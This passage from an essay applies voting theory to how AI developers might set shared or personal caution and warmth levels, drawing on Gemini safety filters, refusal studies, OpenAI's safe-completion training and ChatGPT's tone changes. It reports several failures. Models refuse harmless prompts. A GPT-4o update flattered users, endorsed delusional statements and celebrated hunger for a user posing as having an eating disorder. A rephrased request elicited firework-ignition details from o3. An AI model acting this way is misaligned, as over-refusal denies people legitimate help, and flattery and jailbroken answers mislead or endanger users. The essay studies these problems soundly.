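A developer that relies on a narrow set of possible rankings also has to be right about that set. Suppose the security researcher, one of five stakeholders, ranks the values 25, 0, 50, 75, 100. Two of the others like 50 best, and two like it least and prefer 0 to 100. If the researcher truthfully reports being single-peaked, 50 stays. If the researcher claims to be single-dipped, the stakeholders vote between 0 and 100, and 0 wins, which the researcher prefers to 50. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues raise this doubt about the original model. A town may know every home address, but some parents would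 rather have a nursery near their workplace. Likewise, a company may use today's model at 50 while planning a product that needs 25.

Even knowing where people's peaks and dips are doesn't guarantee a compromise. Thomson (2023), in *Where should your daughter go to college?*, considers two people, one known to be single-peaked and the other single-dipped, whose peak and dip are at the same known place. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues report that only dictatorial rules are both strategy-proof and efficient in this case.

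Suppose the shared location is 50. Always choosing 50 makes the single-peaked person a dictator, and letting the single-dipped person pick an end makes that person the dictator instead. A fixed compromise at 25 is strategy-proof because it ignores all reports, but it isn't efficient, since both people may prefer 90. The single-peaked person may mind a low setting much more than a high one.

This is consistent with the earlier rule for one user and one firm, which is efficient and has no dictator. Under that rule, the firm only has a say when the user's peak is at 100. Once everyone knows that the peak is at 50, the rule always chooses 50, which is the user's favourite.

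### If distance determines every preference

Feigenbaum and Sethuraman let stakeholders keep both their shape and their location private, but assume that everyone judges values by distance. On a scale from 0 to 100, a single-dipped stakeholder's benefit is the chosen value's distance from the dip, and a single-peaked stakeholder's benefit is 100 minus its distance from the peak.

The developer can therefore run the majority vote between the ends that guarantees a third of the best possible total without knowing anyone's shape. The same is true of the lottery that guarantees 13/23, or about 57%. A simpler lottery tosses a coin between 0 and 100, with no input from stakeholders. Each stakeholder's benefits at the two ends average exactly 50 points, whatever their shape and location. Since nobody can get more than 100, the coin guarantees half of the best total.

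Better lotteries may exist, but Feigenbaum and Sethuraman prove that no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee more than about 87% of the best total. They leave open what is possible between 57% and 87%. If the developer cares about the worst-off stakeholder, no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee more than two thirds of what the best setting would provide. Both limits hold even if every stakeholder is single-dipped.

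These are guarantees for the worst case, and a typical group does better. Take the five stakeholders with peaks at 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90 and a firm with a dip at 55 that judges by distance. The firm prefers 0 to 100 because 0 is further from 55, so it can't be Firm E, which likes 100 best. The stakeholders at 20 and 35 also prefer 0, those at 60 and 90 prefer 100, and the one at 50 is indifferent. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman's rule counts indifferent stakeholders as votes for the upper end, which makes this a three-three tie. The rule also settles ties in favor of the upper end, so the setting is 100.

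| How the developer decides | Setting | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote between the ends | 100 | 300 |
| The 13/23 lottery | 0, 50 or 100 | 314 on average |
| Median of the peaks, if the firm is honest | 50 | 410 |
| Median of the peaks, if the firm claims a peak at 0 | 35 | 410 |

No setting gives a total benefit above 410. In this group, the firm's lie leaves the total unchanged, while the strategy-proof vote reduces it by more than a quarter. The firm gains 15 points from the lie, and the single-peaked stakeholders together lose 15. A developer that cares mainly about total benefit might reasonably tolerate the lie here, though the single-peaked stakeholders could object.

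### What could count as evidence of shape

To use the rules for known shapes, a developer needs evidence of each stakeholder's shape other than the stakeholder's own report. In the examples of Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues, an observable fact provides that evidence. Parents are likely to want a nursery nearby, and dog owners are likely to want a dog park. No similarly visible fact shows which shape a stakeholder has when the question is how cautious a model should be.

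On a continuous scale, the developer needs to guard against only one kind of lie. Single-dipped stakeholders have no influence there, so they may want to pass as single-peaked. Single-peaked stakeholders have no reason to pass as single-dipped, because they would lose their vote. If a stakeholder whose peak is above the median did this, the median would either stay where it is or move further from that peak. The developer can therefore ask for proof only from those who claim to be single-peaked. On a scale with a few levels, it would have to check both groups, as the example of the user who posed as a firm shows.

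A company's business model is the most direct evidence, because it explains why a middle setting would hurt. Firm A's total costs, for example, are 10, 15, 17, 14 and 11 at settings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The developer could ask to see the accounts, but they only show what the firm pays at the current setting. The other figures are forecasts. If Firm A overstates the cost of handling refusals by 4 at 75 and by 8 at 100, its totals become 10, 15, 17, 18 and 19, which are the costs of a single-peaked firm with its peak at 0. An auditor would have trouble disproving the inflated figures, since the firm may never have used a model at either setting.

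Past statements are more reliable if the stakeholder made them before anyone expected a vote. A firm that complained two years ago that half-cautious models served it worse than either extreme had little reason to invent the complaint. This evidence becomes less reliable each time the developer uses it, because companies learn that their blog posts and conference talks affect how the next consultation will classify them and can write with that in mind. A large company has also probably said enough over the years to support either shape.

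Legal duties are harder to fake, because the developer can read the law, but they reveal less about the shape of a stakeholder's preferences. A firm that must block certain material for children may need a setting of at least 60. It could like 60 best and higher settings less, or it could like 60 least because it would need both filters and staff there. A company with several subsidiaries can also choose which of them answers the consultation, and so which country's law appears to bind it.

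Whatever evidence the developer accepts becomes part of the rule. If stakeholders can fake it at no cost, the impossibility theorem applies as though the developer had asked them which shape they have. If faking it is expensive, the theorem no longer settles the matter, because a stakeholder has to gain more from the lie than the forgery costs. Suppose Firm A passes as a sixth single-peaked stakeholder, with a peak at 0. The setting falls from 50 to 35, and if Firm A's costs change evenly between levels, they fall from 17 to about 15.8. Evidence that costs more than about 1.2 to forge would deter it. The developer therefore doesn't need perfect proof, but it does need some idea of how much each firm could gain by lying.

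Mistakes in the classification harm honest stakeholders. On a continuous scale, a single-peaked user without convincing evidence loses their vote, and small organisations are more likely than large ones to lack the documents to prove their case. A lenient standard of evidence gives some firms a vote that they will use strategically. The developer could reduce the incentive to prepare false evidence by classifying everyone from existing records before it announces the consultation, but that would work properly only once.

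### Drawing one stakeholder at random

A developer can avoid the question of shape by drawing a stakeholder at random and adopting that person's favourite value, a procedure called random dictatorship. A stakeholder's report matters only if they are drawn, and then they get the value they reported, so nobody has a reason to lie. Zeng (2016) notes in *Three Essays on Random Mechanism Design* that random dictatorship is strategy-proof for any set of preferences.

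With the five single-peaked stakeholders and Firm E, the setting is 20, 35, 50, 60, 90 or 100, each with probability one in six. The average is about 59. The stakeholder who wants 50 would get it under the median of the peaks, but now has an even chance of a setting at least 30 points away. Caution has a one-in-three chance of ending up at 90 or above, although only two of the six stakeholders want it higher than 60.

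Random dictatorship gives every stakeholder the same chance of deciding, which is fairer than an ordinary dictatorship. Its main drawback, which Zeng emphasises, is that it never chooses a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose 51 stakeholders rank the values 0, 50, 100 and the other 49 rank them 100, 50, 0. Random dictatorship chooses 0 with probability 51% and 100 with probability 49%. If everyone thinks 50 is nearly as good as their favourite, they would all rather have 50 for certain.

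Another lottery that can produce the compromise is to draw two of the three values at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is also strategy-proof for any preferences. In this group, 0 would win against either of the others and 50 would beat 100, so the setting would be 50 a third of the time. But even if all 100 stakeholders liked 0 best, the draw would leave it off the ballot a third of the time, and the setting would be a value that nobody liked best.

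With three levels, the developer can't have both advantages, because the two shapes cover every ranking. Gibbard proved that in this case every strategy-proof lottery that respects unanimous first choices is a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal chances. Zeng shows that for some other sets of preferences, rules without chance must be dictatorial but such lotteries need not be random dictatorships. With four or more levels, a better lottery might therefore exist for stakeholders of unknown shape, but neither result establishes whether one does.

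Random dictatorship also requires the developer to check who its stakeholders are. If Firm E enters the draw as five separate subsidiaries, there are ten names instead of six, and its chance of setting caution at 100 rises from one in six to one in two.

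## Google's adjustable content filters and whether caution is one number

Every rule so far chooses one number for everybody. Google already offers something like a caution setting in the content filters around its Gemini models, but there are several filters, and each business that builds on the models chooses how strict to make them.

Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the Gemini API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models), lists adjustable filters for five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past the filters). Each filter has four levels.

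| Level | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Block few | Content with a high probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | Content with a medium or high probability |
| Block most | Content with a low, medium or high probability |

All five filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, including the current Gemini 4 Argon. Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Customers cannot switch off Google's other protections. According to *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide for app developers, these cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Google also blocks responses that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as national ID numbers.

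The levels in the table depend on how likely content is to be unsafe, not on how much harm it could do. Google compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The filter might rate the first as more likely to be unsafe, although many readers would find the second more violent.

Customers who use Gemini through Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, get a different filtering method by default. As defined in Google's *Safety and content filters*, this method blocks content if either the probability or the severity of harm reaches the chosen level. One sample response in that document has a negligible probability of being hate speech but a "low" severity rating. At the strictest level, the default method would block this response, but a filter that uses only probability would allow it. Two customers can therefore choose the same level and get filters of different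 strictness.

### What customers share

Each customer chooses its own level in every category. Google's example is video game dialogue, where a customer might allow more dangerous content. A homework app for children might block most of it. Neither choice affects the other customer, so they have nothing to vote on and no reason to misstate their preferences. But the game's players share one setting, so the studio faces the developer's problem on a smaller scale.

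Google sets the fixed protections, the available categories and levels, the defaults, the software that rates content and the model's training for all customers. Stakeholders could vote on a default, but the result would matter less than a vote on a setting nobody can change, because a customer who dislikes the default can pick another level. The default matters most to customers who never look at the settings. It also matters to stakeholders such as the child-safety group, who care what other people's apps allow and can't adjust those apps themselves.

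Google has changed the defaults and the categories over time. In an early edition of the guide, the default was "Block some" in every category. In a later edition, Google no longer blocked content by default in most categories for its newer stable models. Google's *Safety settings* listed six categories for PaLM, the model family before Gemini, including violent and medical content. A vote on the PaLM defaults would have given Google no separate instructions for hate speech or jailbreaks.

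### Separate votes for separate settings

Suppose a developer wanted all its customers to share the same filter levels. Five categories with four levels each allow 1,024 combinations, and a customer who wants strict filtering of sexual content but loose filtering of dangerous content can't express that with a single number. The obvious approach is to take the median of the customers' preferred levels separately in each category.

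This is strategy-proof if everyone's preferences are single-peaked in each category and *separable*, meaning that a stakeholder ranks the values of one setting in the same order whatever the values of the others. A report about hate speech then affects only the hate speech setting, and a stakeholder gets the best available result there by reporting honestly. For the same reason, the developer could use a two-step rule in each category to give single-dipped firms a say, as in the five-level example. A firm could be single-peaked about one category and single-dipped about another, as long as the developer knew which kind of preference it had in each.

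*Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1981 working paper, published 1983) proves that separate votes are also the only strategy-proof option when settings can take any value and preferences are separable and single-peaked. The result assumes that if all stakeholders have the same favourite combination, the rule chooses it. Each setting then has its own strategy-proof rule, which uses only the stakeholders' favourite values for that setting. The developer therefore can't compensate a group that loses on hate speech by giving it more influence over sexual content.

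Taking the median vote separately for each filter can leave everyone worse off. Suppose three groups vote on hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Each group wants 100 in a different category and 0 in the other two. Two of the three groups therefore vote for 0 in every category, so all three medians are 0. If the groups judge results by straight-line distance from their favourite combination, this outcome is 100 points away for each group. Setting all three filters to 30 would be about 82 points away, so all three groups would prefer it.

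Taking a separate median for each category also lets groups gain by coordinating false reports, which no group of stakeholders could do when the developer took the median for a single setting. If the first two groups both report 50, 50 and 0, the result is 50, 50 and 0, which is about 71 points from each of their favourites and about 122 from the third group's. They gain because straight-line distance gives one large error more weight than several small ones. If the groups instead measured distance by adding the differences in each category, the first two would gain nothing, and all three would prefer 0 everywhere to 30 everywhere.

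### When one setting depends on another

Preferences about filters are often not separable. A game studio might accept a loose filter for dangerous content only if a strict jailbreak filter stops players from tricking the model into giving real instructions. Suppose its favourite levels are 30 for dangerous content (*D*) and 60 for jailbreaks (*J*), and its loss from any other combination is

*loss* = (*D* − 30)² + (*J* − 60)² + (*D* − 30)(*J* − 60)

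The last term links the two settings. If the jailbreak filter is looser than the studio wants, a stricter filter for dangerous content makes up for some of the loss.

Two other stakeholders want jailbreak levels of 10 and 20, so the median is 20. They want 10 and 90 for dangerous content, so the studio's report is the median there. If the studio honestly reports 30, its loss is 1,600. But with the jailbreak filter at 20, it would prefer 50 for dangerous content, and reporting 50 reduces its loss to 1,200.

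The developer could settle the jailbreak level and announce it before asking about dangerous content. The studio can then answer honestly, but somebody else may have a reason to lie in the first vote. In a case adapted from Border and Jordan's proof, one stakeholder sets the jailbreak level and the studio then sets the level for dangerous content. The first stakeholder wants 20 for jailbreaks and 10 for dangerous content. If it chooses 20, the studio responds with 50, which is 40 points too high for the first stakeholder. If it chooses 36, the studio responds with 42, and the straight-line distance from the first stakeholder's preferred combination falls from 40 to about 36.

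Border and Jordan prove that once stakeholders may have losses with even a slight link between settings, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous favourites is dictatorial. In practice, the size of the link affects how much a stakeholder can gain by lying. If the studio's last term were a tenth as large, its best lie would reduce its loss by 4 instead of 400. A developer could reasonably tolerate an incentive that small and keep the separate medians. Where two categories are closely linked, as jailbreaks and dangerous content probably are, the developer could combine them into one setting before the vote.

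### Single-dipped preferences about two settings

With two settings, the possible combinations form an area instead of a line. Öztürk and colleagues study stakeholders who each have one worst point in such an area and want the result as far from it as possible. If the area is a triangle with all angles under 90 degrees, different worst points produce all six rankings of the three corners. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then applies, so every strategy-proof and Pareto efficient rule is dictatorial. They prove the same for most other polygons by a longer argument.

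Two settings from 0 to 100 form a square, which is one of the exceptions. The developer can hold a separate majority vote between 0 and 100 for each setting, which Öztürk and colleagues note is strategy-proof and efficient. If three of five firms have dips below 50 for hate speech and four have dips above 50 for dangerous content, the votes set the hate speech filter to 100 and the dangerous content filter to 0. The method also works for more than two settings and for firms that care more about one setting than another.

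Some sensible-looking restrictions remove the exception. If the developer thinks it reckless to leave both filters very loose, it might require the two settings to add up to at least 50. This cuts off one corner of the square and leaves a region with five corners, each of which is the best point for some possible firm. By the theorem, only dictatorial rules are then strategy-proof and efficient. The developer might instead limit how far the combination can move from the current one. If it measures straight-line distance, the allowed region is a disc, and Öztürk, Peters and Storcken (2013) prove in *Strategy-proof location of a public bad on a disc* that this also forces a dictatorship. Limiting each setting separately, for example to between 25 and 100, keeps the region rectangular, so the votes still work.

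### Measuring the caution of trained models

Google's adjustable filters screen text but don't change how the model behaves. When they are off, the remaining caution comes from training and the fixed protections, which are the same for every customer. If training gave each model a single amount of caution, a more cautious model would refuse more harmless requests and give fewer harmful answers, and models plotted on those two measures would fall along one curve.

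*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. Two AI judges classified each of the more than 7.1 million responses as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The correlation between the two kinds of error was −0.032, which is practically zero. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that look dangerous.

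| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata does worse than Qwen on both measures, so the difference between them is in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than in how cautious they are.

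One model's caution can also vary by topic. On a test about hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A vote for a lower overall refusal rate wouldn't necessarily fix these differences between topics.

The models are mostly small and from earlier generations, so the percentages are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The two judges also agreed much less about harmful answers than about refusals. And comparing different models can't show what happens when a developer adjusts one of them.

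*OPIUM* (2026) makes that comparison for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 320 harmful prompts and 318 harmless ones. One way to make a model refuse more is to add a "refusal vector", a fixed change to its internal activity while it processes a prompt. The paper compares this with a method, also called OPIUM, that optimises the change for two objectives at once.

| Version | Complied with harmful prompts | Fully answered harmless prompts |
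|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.50% | 56.29% |
| With the refusal vector | 14.06% | 38.36% |
| With OPIUM | 27.50% | 61.32% |

Like the imagined caution setting, the refusal vector makes the model safer but less useful. OPIUM makes the model both safer and more useful than the original, though the model complies with harmful prompts almost twice as often as it does with the refusal vector. On a Llama model, the improvement for harmless prompts was only about two percentage points. A given method therefore involves trade-offs, but a different method can change which combinations of safety and usefulness are available.

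Refusal rates also don't measure how a model refuses. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale of severity. A model at step 2 may decline the exact request but offer a useful alternative, at step 3 it gives a plain refusal, and at step 5 it may lecture the user or end the conversation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses. A developer could do this without changing the refusal rate, but users would still notice the difference.

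### Training that changes the trade-off

OpenAI made a larger change of this kind with GPT-5. It had trained earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily this approach can fail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. The model answered in full when they phrased the request like a technical exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

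Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the intent. OpenAI first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning with the reward

*reward* = *helpfulness* × *safety*

where both scores run from 0 to 1. To take some invented scores, complete instructions for a dangerous act might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to look for the most useful answer that is still safe, and a bare refusal is rarely the best it can do.

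To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal gets the lowest score and safety advice earns credit. But human reviewers who never saw OpenAI's policy also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

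The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger. GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but it is also a more capable model, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, however, the new method did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activities.

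OpenAI still has to decide how much detail is safe. Its test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable but targeted instructions are not. Stakeholders could disagree about that limit as much as they did about refusals, and they might set it differently for biology than for burglary.

### What a vote on the number would decide

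Suppose stakeholders choose a caution setting of 50 by a strategy-proof vote, and the developer then retrains the model so that its refusals come with useful partial answers. The setting is still 50, based on honest votes about the old model, but a user who wanted 20 because refusals were useless might now be happy with 60.

If better refusals halve Firm A's invented costs for handling them, its total costs at settings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 become 10, 12, 12.5, 9 and 5.5. The firm still likes 50 least, but its favourite value moves from 0 to 100. If the handling costs fall to a tenth of their original level, its total costs fall at each step from setting 0 to setting 100, and it ranks the settings exactly as the child-safety group does. A developer that had classified Firm A as single-dipped would have to check again after retraining.

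Voting on a measured result is more stable than voting on an abstract number, but one measure isn't enough. If stakeholders voted to cap refusals of harmless prompts at 1%, both Qwen and DeepSeek in the first table of test results would qualify. The developer could then choose either model, even though DeepSeek gave unsafe answers more than 180 times as often as Qwen.

It could instead train several versions, discard any that another version beats on both measures, and let stakeholders vote on the rest. Of the five models in that table, DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon would remain. Each step along that list brings fewer unsafe answers and more mistaken refusals, so stakeholders would be choosing along a single dimension of caution. Their preferences are also likely to be single-peaked. A stakeholder who gives each kind of error a fixed weight would never rank Qwen, the middle option, last, because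 it is far better than DeepSeek on one measure and far better than Falcon on the other.

Other training results could produce the opposite shape. Suppose the three versions had error rates of 0% and 20%, 12% and 12%, and 20% and 0%. A stakeholder who minded both errors equally would get totals of 20, 24 and 20, and would like the middle version least. So whether a stakeholder's preferences have a peak or a dip can depend on which models the developer has managed to train.

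A vote among versions is binding only for the versions on the ballot. Google similarly keeps its filters unchanged for a model it has already released but reserves the right to change them for future models. A developer could tie each vote to one release and promise that later versions would do at least as well on both measures. If stakeholders cared only about those two measures, a version that met this promise would need no new vote. The developer would have to hold another vote if a later version did better on one measure and worse on the other.

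## ChatGPT's warmth and the move from a shared setting to a personal one

In response to its users, OpenAI has repeatedly changed how warm ChatGPT sounds, without a formal vote. Warmth can go on the same scale as caution, where 0 is a curt, impersonal chatbot and 100 is an effusive one. In April 2025, OpenAI was still looking for one tone to suit everybody, but by the end of that year each user could ask for more or less warmth.

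### From flattery to complaints of coldness

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model endorsing harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

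Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials went well.

Users next complained that ChatGPT was cold. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, they objected that its answers were shorter and less engaging, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within five days, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Three days later, it made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported a backlash against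 that change too. In a post that BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the real solution was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more.

In November, OpenAI made the default warmer again and added styles such as Professional and Candid. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) said people had "strong and varied preferences" about tone. The warmth control followed on 19 December. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* lists three options: more, less and default.

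### Why the feedback was not a strategy-proof vote

OpenAI used ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage patterns to judge the April update. In August it also responded to complaints. None of these signals is a strategy-proof vote, and complaints are the easiest to exaggerate.

In a hypothetical example, five users prefer warmth levels of 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90. Each complains only if ChatGPT is more than 30 points from their favourite. Warmth starts at 65, and the developer moves it 5 points at a time until equal numbers complain that it is too high and too low. At 65, only the user who wants 20 complains, so the developer lowers it to 60 and then to 55, where it stops because the user who wants 90 also starts complaining. If that user had complained from the start, the setting would have stayed at 65. The other three users never complain, so they have no influence.

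Users can also gain by lying in their ratings. Suppose a developer chooses the warmth level that the most users approve of, and 50 and 80 are tied. A user who wants 80 can break the tie by giving a thumbs-down to answers at 50 that they find acceptable.

OpenAI's posts don't suggest that anybody did this in April 2025. The ratings may have been honest, but users liked individual answers that OpenAI later judged bad for them, and a strategy-proof rule would not have fixed that.

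The return of GPT-4o is a clearer case of a developer rewarding loud complaints. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it restored the model after feedback from "a subset" of paying users, who wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder also attributes the decision to users who "pushed back hard". These users may have been sincere, but people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to write in, and the next dissatisfied group could see that protest worked.

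By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and OpenAI retired it the following month. That figure doesn't measure how many people wanted it in August 2025, because free users couldn't select it and OpenAI had since made its newer models warmer.

### The missing evidence about peaks and dips

The record does not show whether users' preferences about warmth were single-peaked or single-dipped. Complaints that one version is too warm and the next too cold are consistent with most people having a peak near the middle, but also with two camps that each want a different end of the scale. To tell which kind of preference a person has, OpenAI would need to know how that person ranks at least three levels of warmth, and its posts include no such data.

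Some users could conceivably have single-dipped preferences about warmth. Fortune (2026) quotes a GPT-4o user who wrote that most models merely say "I love you", whereas GPT-4o "made me feel it". Someone like that might find half-hearted warmth worse than none, but we can't tell from the quotation whether this user would choose a cold model over a lukewarm one.

TechCentral.ie reported users' complaints that GPT-5 was also slower and allowed fewer messages. Someone who preferred GPT-4o therefore didn't necessarily want more warmth.

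Data from the warmth control would help only a little in telling the two kinds of preference apart. A user who selects "more" could be single-peaked or single-dipped. A user who deliberately selects the middle can't be single-dipped, because a single-dipped person's favourite is always one of the ends. But users who have never opened the settings are also in the middle, so a middle setting alone doesn't rule out single-dipped preferences.

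### When each user chooses

The shape of users' preferences matters much less when the setting is personal. If the five users each set their own warmth, they all get their favourite. Under the shared median of 50, their distances from their favourites added up to 95 points. As with Google's filters, nobody has a reason to lie. A single-dipped user picks the end they prefer. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is no obstacle, because it concerns a single outcome that everybody shares.

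Only the default and the range of values users may choose from still need to be aggregated. The default still matters a great deal. Komando claimed in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (October 2026) that most people had never opened ChatGPT's tone settings. Those people are probably also the least likely to answer a consultation about the default.

OpenAI kept adjusting the default after it introduced the warmth control. According to its release notes, OpenAI made the tone more conversational in January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" in February, then introduced a new default model in May that used fewer unnecessary emojis. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that even subtle changes in tone can trigger a backlash.

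The latest reversal was in how often ChatGPT used people's names. In September 2026, some users complained that it addressed them by name in nearly every response. After the release of GPT-6.2 in late November, others complained that it never did. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* that OpenAI admitted it had "overcorrected" and began restoring the use of names in December. The controls from December 2025 covered warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis, but not names, so users were still arguing over a shared default for those.

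A developer can also base a default on what people choose for themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for people newly connecting their health data, so that ChatGPT could use it without asking each time, except for sensitive actions. It said that more than 70% of users of the health feature already allowed this. Such choices are better evidence than complaints, because anyone who chooses insincerely gets a setting they don't want. To set a default for warmth this way, however, OpenAI would have to leave out everyone who had never used the control, since their settings reflect the previous default rather than their wishes.

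Personal settings also last only as long as the developer supports them. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew a style called Nerdy and moved its users to the default. Earlier that year, it had accidentally shortened the "Extended" thinking time that users could select for harder questions in GPT-5.2, and the error lasted several weeks.

### When warmth is not a private matter

Warmth mostly affects the person who chooses it, so it is a good candidate for a personal setting. But OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions among the risks of the April update, and a user's anger or impulsive actions can harm other people.

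Choosing a warmth setting can also change what a user wants, by making them dependent on the chatbot. Suppose a lonely user sets warmth at 90, comes to rely on the chatbot and then wants 95. This complicates the usual argument for letting people choose, which is that they know what they want. It isn't obvious whether the developer should respect the new preference or the earlier one.

Some people may also want behaviour that would hurt them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked GPT-4o for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it provided. A person who really had the illness might have rated that answer highly and chosen more answers like it.

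One response is to separate warmth from flattery. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, it defined warmth as small acknowledgements that make a conversation more personable, and sycophancy as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. OpenAI found no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests, but it describes keeping the two apart as an ongoing research challenge. If training can do this, each user can choose their own level of warmth while the developer limits flattery for everyone.

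Another response is to restrict what some users can choose. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, which adds content protections that the teenagers can't switch off. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply safeguards to those who seemed to be under 18. Adults it misclassifies can verify their age with a selfie.

People then argue over these limits. According to Fortune, GPT-4o's devoted users objected to GPT-5.2 partly because its guardrails discouraged the relationships they had formed with the older model. The newer models already let users adjust warmth, but that setting can't satisfy people who want something outside the permitted range.

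### Low caution and harm to other people

Letting each user choose works much worse for caution than for warmth. If a user sets caution to 0 and gets help with fraud, the victim is someone else. A personal setting also gives the child-safety group no influence over what others can get from the model.

Against a determined misuser, a personal setting offers only as much protection as its lower limit. Suppose the five users set their own caution at 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90. The average is 51, almost the same as the shared median of 50, but somebody who intends to misuse the model will choose the lowest setting available. That person faced a caution level of 50 under the shared setting and now faces 0, which none of the five wanted.

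The developer could therefore let users choose any value from 50 to 100. This is better than a shared setting of 50 for the users who want 60 and 90, and it makes no difference to those who want 20 and 35. Nobody can use a less cautious model than before. Google's adjustable filters work similarly, with the fixed protections as the lower limit.

### Voting on the limits

Somebody still has to choose the lower limit, which is again a shared decision. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that users should be able to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour where this was "safe and feasible". It also said it was exploring democratic feedback on the defaults, and it later held a public consultation. But people can disagree about what is safe as much as about a single setting.

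Raising the lower limit never benefits users who care only about their own use, including single-dipped users, because it can only take options away from them. Firm A's costs are lowest at 0 and almost as low at 100, so it prefers a lower limit of 0. Once the limit is high enough to make 100 its cheapest option, the firm doesn't care how much higher it goes. Its preference about the limit therefore has no dip, although its preference about the setting does.

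Suppose the five users care only about their own use, and two other groups join the vote. People harmed by misuse want a lower limit of 60, and the child-safety group wants 100. The user whose favourite setting is 50 is equally happy with any lower limit from 0 to 50, so that user has no single honest answer. The result depends on how the developer words the question.

| What the developer asks the users | All seven reports | Median |
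|---|---|---|
| Which limit leaves you the most choice? | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 60, 100 | 0 |
| What is the highest limit that would cost you nothing? | 20, 35, 50, 60, 90, 60, 100 | 60 |

The limit moves by 60 points even though all the answers are honest. A limit of 20 would be better for both groups than 0 and would not make the five users worse off. In a real consultation with millions of users, however, somebody would almost certainly want 0, so any limit that restricted users' choices would make someone worse off.

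If the same seven stakeholders voted on one shared setting, the median would also be 60. The users who want 60 and 90 would have a reason to vote for caution, because they would have to use the result themselves. With a personal setting, they can protect themselves and may stop caring about the limit. The groups that worry about harm to others would then lose these users as allies.

Single-dipped preferences can also return if some campaigners want the strictest possible limit but would rather have no limit than a weak one. On a continuous scale, a strategy-proof rule would have to ignore these campaigners, just as it ignored the single-dipped firms.

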